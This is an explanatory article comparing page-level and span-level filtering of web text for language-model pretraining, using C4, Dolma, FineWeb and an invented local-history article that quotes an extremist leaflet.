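# Page-level versus span-level filtering of web text, and what each teaches a language model

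## How a web page becomes training text, and where a filter can cut

Most of the text a language model learns from comes from web pages. Developers filter these pages before training, partly to remove spam and menus and partly to keep toxic or extremist language out of the model. Page-level filtering keeps or discards each page as a whole, while span-level filtering removes or neutralises part of a page and keeps the rest. The results differ because harmful passages often appear in pages that are otherwise worth keeping, such as a news report that quotes a threat or a long forum thread with one abusive reply.

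A page, or document, is the text that software extracts from one web address. A span is any continuous part of a page, such as a phrase, sentence, line or paragraph. A token is a word or word fragment that a language model reads and predicts. Token-level filtering, which decides about each token separately, is the finest form of span-level filtering.

### From crawl to tokens

Developers who publish their methods mostly start from Common Crawl, an organisation that regularly copies a large sample of the web. Its August 2026 crawl holds 2.14 billion pages (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026, *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*). Common Crawl distributes each crawl as raw server responses, with all the HTML code a browser needs, and as plain text. When compressed, the August 2026 raw files take up 84.78 tebibytes and the text files take up 5.84, about 7% as much.

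A program called an extractor selects which text to keep from a web page. One common extractor, jusText, splits the page into blocks and classifies each as content or boilerplate based on its length, link density and share of very common words. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran three extractors on the same raw pages and then applied identical filters. Of the pages that passed the filters with at least one extractor, only 39% passed with more than one. jusText also tended to remove tables entirely. Extraction therefore cuts parts of a page before any check for harmful content, and it affects which pages later filters keep.

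*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives document counts for the filtering steps below. The developers began with 252.6 billion documents. A blocklist (a list of words or web addresses whose presence triggers removal) and rules about length, symbols, repetition and language reduced these to 38.8 billion. Removing exact and near duplicates left 9.8 billion. These steps mostly discarded whole documents. The next step cut passages from within documents if they were 500 bytes or longer and occurred repeatedly across the collection, keeping at least one copy of each. This removed 14% of the text but barely changed the number of documents. Developers therefore already cut spans such as headers and footers out of pages, and the open question is whether to treat harmful passages the same way.

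The Olmo developers then sorted the pages by topic and quality and drew a training mix of 5.93 trillion tokens, 76.1% of them from web pages. A web page in the pool they drew from has about 840 tokens on average, at about 4.5 bytes per token.

In the last step, a program called a tokeniser splits the text into tokens. A model can read only a limited length at once, so a long document may become several training examples, as Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*. An average page usually fits into one example.

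### The loss is a sum over tokens

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a large body of text. At each position the model has the preceding tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, write the loss for a whole text as a sum. For a text of n tokens:

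L = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ, where ℓᵢ = −log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

A token adds 0.69 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of 50%, and 4.6 if the model gave it 1%. Yuan and colleagues checked 128 positions with GPT-2-large, an older OpenAI model that they had trained from scratch. The original tokens added 4.0 on average, and tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary added 17.4. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the sum.

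Because the loss is a sum, a developer can leave out single terms. Give each term a weight m, which is either 1 or 0:

L = m₁ℓ₁ + m₂ℓ₂ + … + mₙℓₙ

Discarding a page has the same effect as setting the weights of all its tokens to zero. Setting only some of them to zero trains the model to predict only the rest. Each token appears in the sum first as the thing to predict, and then in every later term as part of what the model predicts from. Yuan and colleagues call these the token's target role and its context role. A zero weight removes only the target role, so the developer has to alter the text to remove the context role as well.

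### One page under different filters

An invented example is a web page with a 1,000-token local history article about a mill town in the 1930s. Tokens 401 to 460 quote a leaflet that an extremist party pushed through letterboxes. The last 540 tokens describe who printed the leaflet and how the town reacted.

| Treatment | Tokens the model reads | Tokens it learns to predict | What stands in the leaflet's place |
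|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1,000 | 1,000 | The leaflet |
| Page-level filtering | 0 | 0 | Nothing, and the article is gone too |
| Deletion of the span | 940 | 940 | Nothing; token 461 follows token 400 |
| Loss masking | 1,000 | 940 | The leaflet, as context only |
| Placeholder removal | 1,000, of which 60 are blank | 940 | 60 blank tokens |

Deletion, loss masking and placeholder removal all keep the same 940 tokens of local-history text, but each puts them in a different context. Suppose token 400 is the colon after "the leaflet read". Deleting the span teaches the model to follow that colon with a sentence about the printer, and moves every later token 60 positions earlier.

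Loss masking leaves a span in the text for the model to read but doesn't train the model to predict it. The loss weights for tokens 401 to 460 are set to zero. The article stays coherent, and the model still learns to predict the town's reaction with the leaflet in its context. Placeholder removal also sets the loss weights to zero, but it replaces each token of the span with a special blank token. The leaflet's words disappear from the context, leaving a gap of 60 tokens. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested both methods and call the second one "removal", which is easy to confuse with deletion.

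### Scores, thresholds, precision and recall

A filter first has to find the harmful text. Albalak and colleagues describe every selection method as a function that scores a piece of text and a rule for acting on the score. For toxic text, the function is usually a classifier, a small model, trained on labelled examples, that returns a score between 0 and 1. The rule is usually a threshold, the score above which the filter acts. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful text but also removes more harmless text.

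*Dolma* (2024), which describes an open training corpus, compares two thresholds for filtering sentences from web text. A threshold of 0.4 removed 5.5% to 7.3% of the text, and 0.0004 removed 29.1% to 34.9%. The developers chose 0.4 because they needed the larger volume of text, even though the stricter threshold generally gave better benchmark results.

The result also depends on which unit gets the score. Suppose a classifier gives the leaflet's sentences 0.95 and the rest of the history article 0.02. The page's length-weighted average is about 0.08, so a page filter with a threshold of 0.5 keeps the article with the leaflet in it. A page filter that uses the highest sentence score discards the whole article.

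Precision is the share of removed text that was harmful, and recall is the share of harmful text that the filter removed. Suppose a corpus has 100 pages like the history article, each 1,000 tokens long, and ten of them contain 60 toxic tokens each, for a total of 600. A page filter that discards those ten pages removes 10,000 tokens, including all 600 toxic ones, so its precision is 6% and its recall is 100%. A span filter with 80% precision and 90% recall removes 540 of the toxic tokens and misses 60, and it removes 675 tokens in total (540 divided by 0.8). The page filter therefore removes 9,400 harmless tokens, while the span filter removes 135.

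Every page the filter discards in this example contains toxic text, so its precision is 100% when counted in pages. Its precision in tokens is 6% because the leaflet makes up 6% of the page, and for pages like these no improvement in the page classifier can raise it. Rathi and Radford make the general point that a document filter has to sacrifice token-level precision to reach the same recall as a token filter. Real page classifiers also miss some toxic pages, so their recall is lower than the 100% in this example.

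The 60 tokens that the span filter misses at 90% recall could be one complete leaflet or six stray tokens from each of ten leaflets. A developer might view these two cases quite differently, even though recall is the same.

Rathi and Radford chose the threshold with the highest F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either is low. In the worked corpus, the page filter's F1 is 0.11 and the span filter's is 0.85. F1 weights precision and recall equally, but someone who has text to spare and badly wants to remove the leaflets would put more weight on recall.

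### What counts as toxic

All of these figures depend on knowing which tokens are toxic. Toxicity here means rude, hateful, threatening or sexually explicit language, though in practice it means whatever a given classifier or annotator labels toxic. For most of the past decade the usual classifier was Perspective API, a free service from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw. Jigsaw's *How it Works* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably make someone leave the conversation.

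*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) explains that the annotators whose labels underlie Perspective's scores could label a comment toxic because it was rude or because it might drive people away, whereas the public definition requires both. Perspective also scores text without its context, so the leaflet would get the same score in the history article as on the party's own website. It reads only the first 501 characters of an input, or roughly 110 tokens, so a developer who submitted the history article in one piece would get a score for its opening paragraphs and none for the leaflet.

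An extremist leaflet can be polite, and therefore not toxic in Jigsaw's sense. Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that Perspective systematically misses implicit hate speech, which a reader recognises only with background knowledge.

People also disagree about what is toxic. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts. The higher participants scored on a scale of racist beliefs, the less racist they found the anti-Black posts (a correlation of −0.57). Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, surveyed 17,280 people and found that groups with a history of being harassed, such as LGBTQ+ people and young adults, were more likely to flag a random comment as toxic. Averaging such ratings into one label hides the disagreement without settling it, so a toxicity filter's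 measured precision always depends on whose labels are used.

### Measuring the trained model

Held-out loss measures how badly a model predicts text it was not trained on, usually as an average per token. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale, where a loss of 3.0 becomes about 20. Researchers often compute the loss separately for the target domain, the knowledge a filter should keep out of the model, and for the retained domain, which the filter should leave intact.

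Expected maximum toxicity (EMT) measures how toxic a model's worst output tends to be. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman et al., 2020) gave models 100,000 sentence openings from the web and sampled 25 continuations of each. EMT is the highest Perspective toxicity score among the 25, averaged over the prompts. GPT-2 had an EMT of 0.51 on non-toxic prompts and 0.75 on toxic ones.

Toxicity probability (TP) is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more. For GPT-2, TP was 0.48 on non-toxic prompts and 0.88 on toxic ones. If the worst continuations of three prompts score 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, for example, EMT is 0.5 and TP is one third.

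*Aya Model* (2024), the paper on a multilingual model, notes that both measures rise with the number of continuations. A model sampled ten times per prompt will appear less toxic than the same model sampled 25 times. Any flaws in Perspective also affect both measures. Gehman and colleagues read its score as the probability that a text is toxic. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a collection that was half toxic and half not, unlike any real body of text, so a score of 0.5 has no fixed meaning outside that collection.

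Jigsaw repeatedly retrained the classifier without assigning version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues report that when researchers rescored the prompts in *RealToxicityPrompts* with a later version, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%. EMT scores from 2020 and 2023 may therefore differ even if the models behave identically. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day, after which nobody will be able to rerun the old measurements.

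### The four choices

A developer can discard the whole history article, including the leaflet, or keep the article and cut only the leaflet by deletion, loss masking or placeholder removal.

A third choice is to rewrite or mark the passage. A rewrite might replace the quotation with a neutral sentence about what the party demanded. Marking keeps the words and adds a label. Gehman and colleagues tried an early version of marking, putting a "toxic" or "non-toxic" token at the start of whole documents.

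The developer can instead leave the article unchanged and correct the model later, for instance by training it to refuse certain requests or by screening its output.

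## What C4, Dolma and FineWeb remove, and at what level

C4, Dolma and FineWeb are large collections of web text with published filtering rules, and they treat a harmful passage differently. C4 discards a whole page if it contains one word from a list. Dolma removes the harmful sentence. FineWeb rejects pages from listed websites and otherwise keeps the passage. All three also have quality rules, which sometimes matter more than the harm rules for the leaflet in the history article.

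### C4: line rules and a word blocklist

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a filtered copy of Common Crawl's April 2019 crawl that Google researchers made to train the language model T5. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) describes its filtering rules and examines what they removed.

C4 drops any line that doesn't end in a punctuation mark such as a full stop, and any line of fewer than three words. It discards a whole page if the page has fewer than five sentences, contains the dummy text "lorem ipsum", or is rated less than 99% likely to be English by a language detector. It also deletes Wikipedia's citation markers, such as "[citation needed]", from inside a line (Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter, 2025, *FinerWeb-10BT*).

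C4 filters harmful content with a separate word blocklist, and discards the whole page if any listed word occurs on it. The list began as a way to keep bad words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. It contains slurs and obscenities, but also ordinary words such as "sex".

Dodge and colleagues also produced a version of C4 without the blocklist, which shows how much text the list removes. That version has 395 million pages and 198 billion tokens, compared with 365 million pages and 156 billion tokens in the standard version. The blocklist therefore removes about 8% of the pages but 21% of the tokens. The removed pages average 1,400 tokens, and the remaining pages about 430. This is roughly as expected from a rule that discards a page for a single listed word, since every extra word is another chance of a match. Long articles and forum threads, where a harmful passage is most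 likely to be a small part of the whole, are the most likely to be removed.

Dodge and colleagues sorted a random sample of 100,000 discarded pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics. A page in the medical group could still contain an abusive passage, so the remaining 69% weren't all removed by mistake, but much of what C4 lost was clearly not pornography. The filter also removed some dialects and topics at much higher rates than others, and it keeps hateful text that avoids the listed words.

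### Dolma: sentences, with some exceptions

The Allen Institute for AI built the web part of Dolma from 25 Common Crawl snapshots taken between 2020 and 2023. The Dolma paper and its datasheet (a standard questionnaire about a dataset, printed as an appendix) give the main rules for these pages. The percentages have different bases, so they can't be added.

| Rule for web pages in Dolma | What it removes | Amount |
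|---|---|---|
| English score below 0.5 | Page | 61.7% of the data by size |
| Address already seen | Page | 53.2% of pages |
| Unusual length, symbols or repetition | Page | 15.2% of characters |
| Missing end punctuation | Paragraph (paper) or page (datasheet) | 22.7% of characters |
| Toxicity score above 0.4 | Sentence | 5.5–7.3% (paper) or 1.01% (datasheet) |
| One to five items of personal data | The item, which a marker replaces | 0.02% of pages (paper) |
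| Six or more items of personal data | Page | 0.001% of pages (paper) |
| Paragraph identical to an earlier one | Paragraph | 18.7% of paragraphs |

Dolma's datasheet lists no blocklist of words or addresses for ordinary web pages. For Reddit posts, which form a separate part of the corpus, the developers excluded 26,123 entire forums that were banned or sexually explicit. Dolma also includes a reprocessed copy of C4, so C4's word blocklist had already filtered some of its text.

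The toxicity filter splits each page into sentences, scores each sentence with two small classifiers, and deletes any sentence that scores above 0.4. The developers trained both classifiers on a public Jigsaw collection of forum comments that annotators had labelled as toxic, obscene, threatening, insulting or hateful towards a group. They trained the "NSFW" classifier on the obscene comments and the "hate" classifier on comments with any of the other labels. Like Perspective, the classifiers don't take context into account.

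*Dolma* isn't entirely consistent about whether toxic sentences were removed individually or along with the documents containing them. The main text and the datasheet's list of processing steps both describe removing sentences. But in a later datasheet answer about offensive content, the developers write that they removed documents containing toxic sentences. Sentence removal is much better supported, because the detailed descriptions agree on it and the later answer is a passing remark.

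The figures for how much text sentence-level filtering removes are harder to reconcile. The main text gives 5.5% to 7.3%, while the datasheet gives 1.01%, less than a fifth as much. They may refer to different stages of the pipeline.

The rejected threshold of 0.0004 was meant to catch sentences with even a trace of toxicity. Most scores lie close to 0 or 1, so moving the threshold between 0.1 and 0.9 would make little difference. Lowering it to 0.0004 would have a larger effect because it would catch some of the many sentences that score near 0.

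To test their filters, the developers trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens each and compared them on benchmarks such as HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most plausible ending for a short description. Models trained on text with the toxic sentences removed did better than models trained on unfiltered text, and adding the quality rules and removing duplicate paragraphs improved the results further. Somewhat surprisingly, the stricter toxicity threshold of 0.0004, which deletes about a third of the text, generally helped more than the looser one. At that threshold, the classifiers probably act as a rough quality filter, removing odd or badly written sentences along with the abusive ones.

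In these experiments, filtering didn't harm the models' general ability. The experiments didn't measure how toxic the models' output was or include a model trained with whole toxic pages removed, so they give no reason to prefer removing toxic sentences over removing whole pages.

Dolma's personal-data filter looks for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. If a page has five or fewer, the filter replaces each one with a marker naming the kind of data. If it has six or more, the filter removes the whole page, because a page with that much personal data probably exposes people in other ways that the filter can't detect. The same reasoning could apply to toxicity, since one abusive sentence may be a quotation, while twenty suggest a problem with the rest of the page. But Dolma's toxicity filter removes only the abusive sentences, no matter how many there are.

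Dolma 3, the successor that the Allen Institute used for its Olmo 3 models, appears to have moved back towards page-level filtering. None of the filtering steps for which *Olmo 3* gives document counts scores sentences for toxicity. The only one that cuts passages looks for repeated text of at least 500 bytes, so the leaflet, at roughly 270 bytes, is too short for it to remove, even if a dozen other websites reprint it.

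### FineWeb: addresses for harm, pages for quality

FineWeb is a 15-trillion-token collection of English web text from Hugging Face. Henriksson and colleagues list its filters as length thresholds, string matching, language and URL filtering, and deduplication. Most of these are meant to improve quality, and only the URL filter targets harmful content. One quality rule discards a page if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters, a pattern typical of menus and product lists.

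In *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) describe how they filtered an earlier corpus, RefinedWeb, by web address. They started from a public blocklist of about 4.6 million domains, intended for use by universities, and added a score for words in the address. One blatantly pornographic term is enough for rejection, but milder words such as "sex" or "webcam" lead to rejection only if two appear, so that medical and legal pages have a better chance of surviving. The domain list matched 0.73% of the 832 million pages they ran it on. They then checked the most frequent matches by hand and took popular blogging platforms and pop-culture news sites off the list.

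The filter uses addresses to avoid the errors that C4's word list makes with legal and medical text and that toxicity classifiers make with text from minorities. But it doesn't examine the page's content, and it mostly blocks pornography. About 4.5 million of the blocked domains are in the "adult" category, and 390 are in the one for hate and racism. An extremist party's own website could easily be missing from such a list, and an address filter can't catch a party leaflet quoted on a local history site.

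FineWeb still contains offensive passages. Henriksson and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, label every line in a sample of 20,000 FineWeb pages. The model put 2,433 of 328,472 lines, or 0.74%, into categories that they later grouped as offensive or inappropriate. The true share might be lower, because the model sometimes labelled mild phrases such as "shut up" as toxic.

FineWeb-Edu is a much smaller selection from FineWeb. A language model rates a sample of pages for educational value, a classifier learns to imitate the ratings, and pages with low scores are discarded. *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) reports that often less than 10% of the text survives this kind of filtering. The filter isn't designed to find abuse, but it presumably removes a lot of it, because abusive threads are rarely educational. *From Data to Device* (Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues,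 2026) describes a German version of the classifier, which scores pages from 0 to 5, with pages below 2 discarded. The paper says the discarded pages often consist of advertisements, social media logs and tables of contents, and are "not necessarily harmful". A good article on the history of fascism would score well, quotations included. Rathi and Radford later used FineWeb-Edu in their token-level filtering experiments.

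### Cutting lines to improve quality

Developers who discard whole pages for harmful content often cut individual lines for quality. RefinedWeb has no filter for toxic text, but it deletes lines that are mostly capital letters, only numbers, a single word, or a count such as "3 likes". In lines of up to ten words, it also deletes phrases such as "Read more..." and keeps the rest of the line.

Penedo and colleagues discard the whole page, rather than just the flagged lines, if those lines contain more than 5% of its words. The leaflet makes up 6% of the history article. If the party printed the leaflet entirely in capitals and the article reproduces it that way, RefinedWeb's rule would flag those lines as it flags a row of capitalised menu buttons, and the whole article would be lost. The rule has no connection to extremism, but here it acts as a page-level filter. It would also remove an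 article that quoted a shop sign or a telegram of that length in capitals.

The RefinedWeb paper also compares the effects of cutting passages of at least 50 tokens that occur word for word elsewhere in the corpus, masking them from the loss, and discarding the pages that contain them. Models trained on text with no other deduplication had the following average accuracy on three benchmarks:

| Treatment of repeated passages | Average accuracy (%) |
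|---|---|
| Left in | 43.5 |
| Loss masking | 45.8 |
| Cutting the passage | 47.2 |
| Discarding every page that contains one | 47.8 |
| Discarding pages above a certain share of repeated text | 48.0 |

Penedo and colleagues regard the last three results as similar and loss masking as worse, and they chose to cut the repeated passages. Loss masking may have done worse because the model still has to read the masked passages, which take up room in training without teaching it to predict anything. These were small experiments that measured only general ability, and repeated text is a different problem from toxic text. But the experiments show that all the main options are practical on web text, and that cutting out a passage needn't make a noticeably worse model than throwing away its page.

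FinerWeb-10BT uses a language model instead of fixed rules to assess lines. Henriksson and colleagues split the text into batches of up to 15 consecutive lines and asked GPT-4o mini to mark each line as clean or make up a label for what was wrong with it. This produced 547 labels. The researchers discarded the rare and doubtful ones and grouped the rest into eight kinds of low-quality line, such as spam, contact details and legal notices. 86% of the lines counted as clean. Two people checked 726 of the lines and agreed with the model fairly well (an average Cohen's kappa of 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give).

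Labelling a whole corpus this way would be expensive, so the researchers trained a much smaller classifier on the labelled lines and ran it on 10 billion tokens of FineWeb. The classifier gave each line a probability of being clean. Removing lines below 0.5 cut the text by 8%, and raising the threshold to 0.9 cut it by 25%.

They then trained small, 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models five times on each version. The models trained on either cleaned version scored higher on HellaSwag than those trained on the original, and matched the original's best score with 32% less training. The gain was small, with final accuracy of about 0.31 on a test where random guessing gets 0.25. The researchers did not compare these results with deleting 25% of the lines at random, which they leave for later work. The experiment does show that a developer can delete a quarter of a corpus in scattered lines, from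 the middle of pages, without making a small model worse at this test.

The method would be less reliable as a toxicity filter. Offensive lines were the hardest category for the classifier to distinguish, and most of its mistakes were bad lines labeled clean. Henriksson and colleagues prefer such errors because they protect good text, but someone trying to remove every threat from a corpus would rather lose some clean lines than keep a bad one.

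FLUX, a pipeline from 2026, deletes bad lines instead of whole pages wherever it can, because its developers argue that page-level rules throw away good text embedded in messy pages. Like RefinedWeb, it rejects pages that lose too much text. Its limit is 5% of a page's tokens, and its developers consider pages that lose more than that too contaminated to be coherent. It still uses address blocklists for adult websites and page-level rules for length and repetition.

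Gowtham and colleagues built up the pipeline in stages and trained a model with 530 million parameters on 10.6 billion tokens from each.

| Stage | Tokens left (billions) | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Address and language filters only | 42.4 | 41.76 |
| Plus page-level rules, including C4's bad-word filter | 23.4 | 44.24 |
| Plus line cleaning | 21.0 | 44.68 |
| FLUX: no bad-word filter, more line rules | 27.2 | 45.45 |

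The final version keeps 30% more text than the one before it and scores higher. The last stage drops C4's bad-word filter and also adds six new line rules. The extra text probably comes from dropping the filter, since more line rules can hardly add text, but either change could explain the higher score, so the score isn't clear evidence against the filter. Each figure also comes from a single training run. A model trained on the restored pages might well be more abusive, and the benchmarks wouldn't detect this because they test knowledge and reasoning.

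### Discarding a page only above a certain share

The filter for ELMOD, a German and English model from the Fraunhofer research institute IIS, is a compromise between C4's one-word rule and Dolma's sentence cuts. Gold and colleagues discard a page if more than one in 200 of its words (a ratio of 0.005) are on the German and English versions of the bad-word list that C4 uses. They chose a ratio to avoid losing pages with only an isolated profanity.

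An English word takes about 1.25 tokens, so the history article has around 800 words. The filter keeps the article if it contains four listed words and removes it if it contains five. The leaflet has about 48 words, so on a web page by itself, a single listed word makes up about 2% of the text and the filter removes the page. The filter can therefore remove the leaflet from the party's website but keep it in the historian's article. A human editor might want roughly the same result, although the rule does not detect quotation.

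However, the rule achieves this only through page length. It still removes a page of fewer than 200 words for one listed word, as C4 does, but it can keep a 10,000-word forum thread that contains 50 of them, even if all 50 are in one vicious exchange. Because the rule keeps or removes whole pages, any abuse in a page it keeps remains in full.

### The history article in all three pipelines

Suppose the history article is on a local website that isn't on any blocklist, is clearly in English and has no other problems. What the filters remove then depends on how the party worded its leaflet and how the historian laid out the page.

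| The leaflet | C4 | Dolma | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentences, with a listed slur | Discards the whole article | Cuts the sentences that score above 0.4 | Keeps everything |
| Polite full sentences, no listed word | Keeps everything | Probably keeps everything | Keeps everything |
| Ten short slogans without end punctuation, no listed word | Cuts the slogans | Depends on scores and layout | Depends on layout |

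C4 removes the 940 tokens of local history along with the slur, because a single listed word removes the whole page. It would also remove them if the leaflet were clean but the historian had mentioned that the mill paid its workers differently according to sex, because "sex" is on the list too.

C4 cuts the slogans, like the menu items, because they have no end punctuation. It would keep "Out with them all!" because of the exclamation mark. Whether FineWeb keeps the slogans depends on how the whole article is split into lines. Ten slogans of 27 characters each count as ten short lines. If the rest of the article has twelve long paragraphs, short lines make up 45% of the total and FineWeb keeps the whole page. If the historian wrote the same text as four very long paragraphs, the share would be 71% and FineWeb would remove the article.

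*Dolma* has two conflicting descriptions of the punctuation rule, and they lead to different outcomes for slogans that score below 0.4. The main text describes a rule that removes paragraphs without end punctuation, which would remove the slogans and keep the article. The datasheet describes a rule that removes pages on which more than half the lines lack end punctuation, which would keep all of the twelve-paragraph version, including the slogans, and remove all of the four-paragraph version.

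Dolma's paragraph deduplication can also remove the leaflet. If many websites quote it in full as a separate paragraph, Dolma deletes every copy after the first. The history article can therefore lose a famous leaflet but would keep an obscure one with the same message.

A real leaflet would probably contain an insult in one sentence and a calmly phrased demand in the next. Dolma's classifiers were trained on rude forum comments, so they are likely to catch the insult but may well miss a demand that certain families leave town by spring. The filter would then delete the first sentence and leave the second directly after the words "the leaflet read". The model would train on an article that makes the party sound more reasonable than it was and omits part of the reason for the townspeople's anger a few lines later.

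## The case for discarding whole pages

A developer who discards the history article because of its leaflet loses 940 tokens of good text to get rid of 60 bad ones. The case for doing so anyway has five premises:

1. A page is often harmful because of its purpose, which may not show in any single sentence.
2. Whole pages are easier to label correctly than sentences.
3. Page filters are cheap.
4. The web has enough other pages to replace the discarded ones.
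5. A page with a passage missing may mislead a model.

The premise about purpose matters most, because if it is true, getting better at cutting sentences will not solve the problem. The other premises, that page filtering takes little computation and that discarded pages are easy to replace, only make it convenient. Extremist material is a good test of the premise about purpose, because much of it is polite and because journalists, courts and scholars quote it at length.

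### Harm without a harmful sentence

Suppose the party that printed the leaflet also has a recruitment page. The page invites families to a summer picnic, describes a hiking club, says that local people have a right to preserve their culture, and gives a contact address. Dolma's sentence filter would probably keep the whole page.

*Very Fine People*, Hemphill's report for the Anti-Defamation League, found that white supremacists swore less than is usual on social media. It compared about 275,000 posts from the white nationalist forum Stormfront and 756,000 from "alt-right" Twitter accounts with 510,000 ordinary Reddit comments. Hemphill argues that swearing less makes white supremacists look respectable and gets their posts past filters that look for offensive words.

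De Gibert, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Hate Speech Dataset from a White Supremacy Forum*, labelled 9,916 Stormfront sentences individually. They labelled 11.3% as hate speech and 86.1% as not hate speech. A request for recordings of National Socialist speeches was labelled as not hate speech because it attacked nobody. Another 1.7% of the sentences were hateful only in combination. In one post, the writer calls something disgusting, then guesses that a woman has African ancestry, then says that this is all wrong, and each sentence could pass as harmless on its own. A filter that applied these labels perfectly, and removed the combinations too, would still leave about 87% of the forum's sentences in the training text.

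However, this evidence counts against toxicity classifiers more than against cutting spans. A page filter that averages the same toxicity scores would keep the recruitment page too. Hemphill also found that white supremacist posts have recognisable features, such as plural nouns for groups ("Jews", "whites") and the word "white" added to terms that don't normally include it. A classifier trained on such features might flag the sentence about preserving culture. It would be less likely to flag the mention of the picnic, which is harmful only as part of this page. The premise therefore holds best for pages written from start to finish for a single purpose.

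Many pages have no single purpose. A forum thread has dozens of authors with different aims, and a news page may have a sober article at the top and abuse in the comments. On such pages each post, article or comment has its own purpose, whereas Stormfront has one purpose across the whole site.

### Extremist sites in C4 and Dolma

A developer can exclude a harmful site entirely by blocking its address. C4's makers relied on a word blocklist instead, and extremist sites got through. In April 2023 the Washington Post ranked the websites in C4 by how much text they supplied. Gizmodo's *Meta's AI Is Partially Trained on Breitbart and Russia Today, Study Finds* reports that Stormfront came 27,505th and the message board 4chan 484,297th. Kiwi Farms, a forum known for harassment campaigns, supplied 0.00004% of the tokens, or about 62,000 of C4's 156 billion. These amounts are tiny, but the pages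 that survived the blocklist were presumably the ones with cleaner language.

Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026), in *Beyond the pale*, searched a random sample of 200,000 documents from Dolma for extremist text. They asked language models whether each document met any of three definitions of extremism. The British government's definition, for example, covers the promotion of an ideology based on violence, hatred or intolerance that aims to destroy other people's rights or overturn democracy. A second model, GPT-4o mini, checked the flagged documents. Mattheis, who studies extremist speech, then read 30 of those it confirmed as extremist.

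| What the 30 flagged texts were | Number |
|---|---|
| Extremist (nine right-wing, one left-wing) | 10 |
| Hate speech without an extremist narrative | 6 |
| News articles about extremism or terrorism | 4 |
| Partisan or violent, but not extremist | 4 |
| Unclear without knowledge of local politics | 4 |
| Written to make extreme ideas seem normal | 1 |
| Harmless | 1 |

Since about half of the flagged texts were extremist or hateful, Nikolaev and Mattheis estimate that roughly one in 2,000 documents in Dolma is. That would be 2.5 million of Dolma's roughly 5 billion non-code documents, or 250,000 if they overcounted tenfold. They consider the rate a lower bound because they couldn't check what the first model had missed. Dolma's sentence filter had presumably already run on the web pages among the extremist or hateful documents, so the finding gives the purpose premise some support, though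 it doesn't show that a page filter would have caught them.

Text written to make extreme ideas seem normal is the closest real match to the recruitment page. Nikolaev and Mattheis note that writers often design such text to break no rules, and they leave open how a filter should treat it.

The results suggest that blocking a list of bad websites would not be enough. The extremist and hateful texts each came from a different site. The most openly extremist sites supplied only one document each to the whole sample, and more came from comment sections and general information sites. Kiwi Farms was an exception, with five documents, and would have been easy to block.

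Blocking a site also removes its harmless pages. *A Weakly Supervised Classifier and Dataset of White Supremacist Language* (2023) describes a collection of 4.3 million posts, mostly from white supremacist sites and organisations. Many of the posts are off-topic and free of ideology. This is a weak objection to blocking Stormfront, since similar homeschooling tips are available elsewhere, but a much stronger one to blocking a large blogging platform that hosts a few extremists.

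One site on Nikolaev and Mattheis's list is an investigative archive of leaked chats from extremist groups. Its publishers want to expose the groups, but the groups wrote the text on its pages. Once an extractor removes the site's name and layout, a page from the archive may look just like a page from the original chat room. The publishers' purpose doesn't affect what the model learns unless it appears in the text.

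### Quoted propaganda and page labels

A news report on an attack may quote the attacker's manifesto, and a court judgment may reprint it as evidence. An academic study may include even more extremist text. The appendix to Nikolaev and Mattheis's paper contains the texts they analysed, so a filter for extremist pages might well discard the paper.

*NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) describes how a classifier that confuses quoting a statement with making it will remove text that quotes hate speech in order to answer it. The paper also notes that speakers can use quotation to hide what they mean. A page of quotations from a manifesto, selected by a supporter, could pass for reporting.

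*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) uses page labels meant to keep the reporting. Its five categories of harm are hate and violence, ideological harm (such as conspiracy theories and health disinformation), sexual content, illegal activities, and self-harm. For each category, a page is "safe" if it is unrelated to the harm, "topical" if it discusses the harm neutrally, and "toxic" if it promotes it. Under hate and violence, the recruitment page would be toxic and the history article would be topical. A developer who discarded only toxic pages would keep the history article, including the leaflet.

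The Microsoft researchers wrote a long prompt that makes GPT-4o apply these labels, and ran it on a million pages from each of three collections.

| Collection | Toxic, any harm | Topical, any harm | Toxic, hate and violence | Topical, hate and violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 3.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 6.8% | 0.3% | 2.8% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 10.6% | 0.3% | 3.5% |

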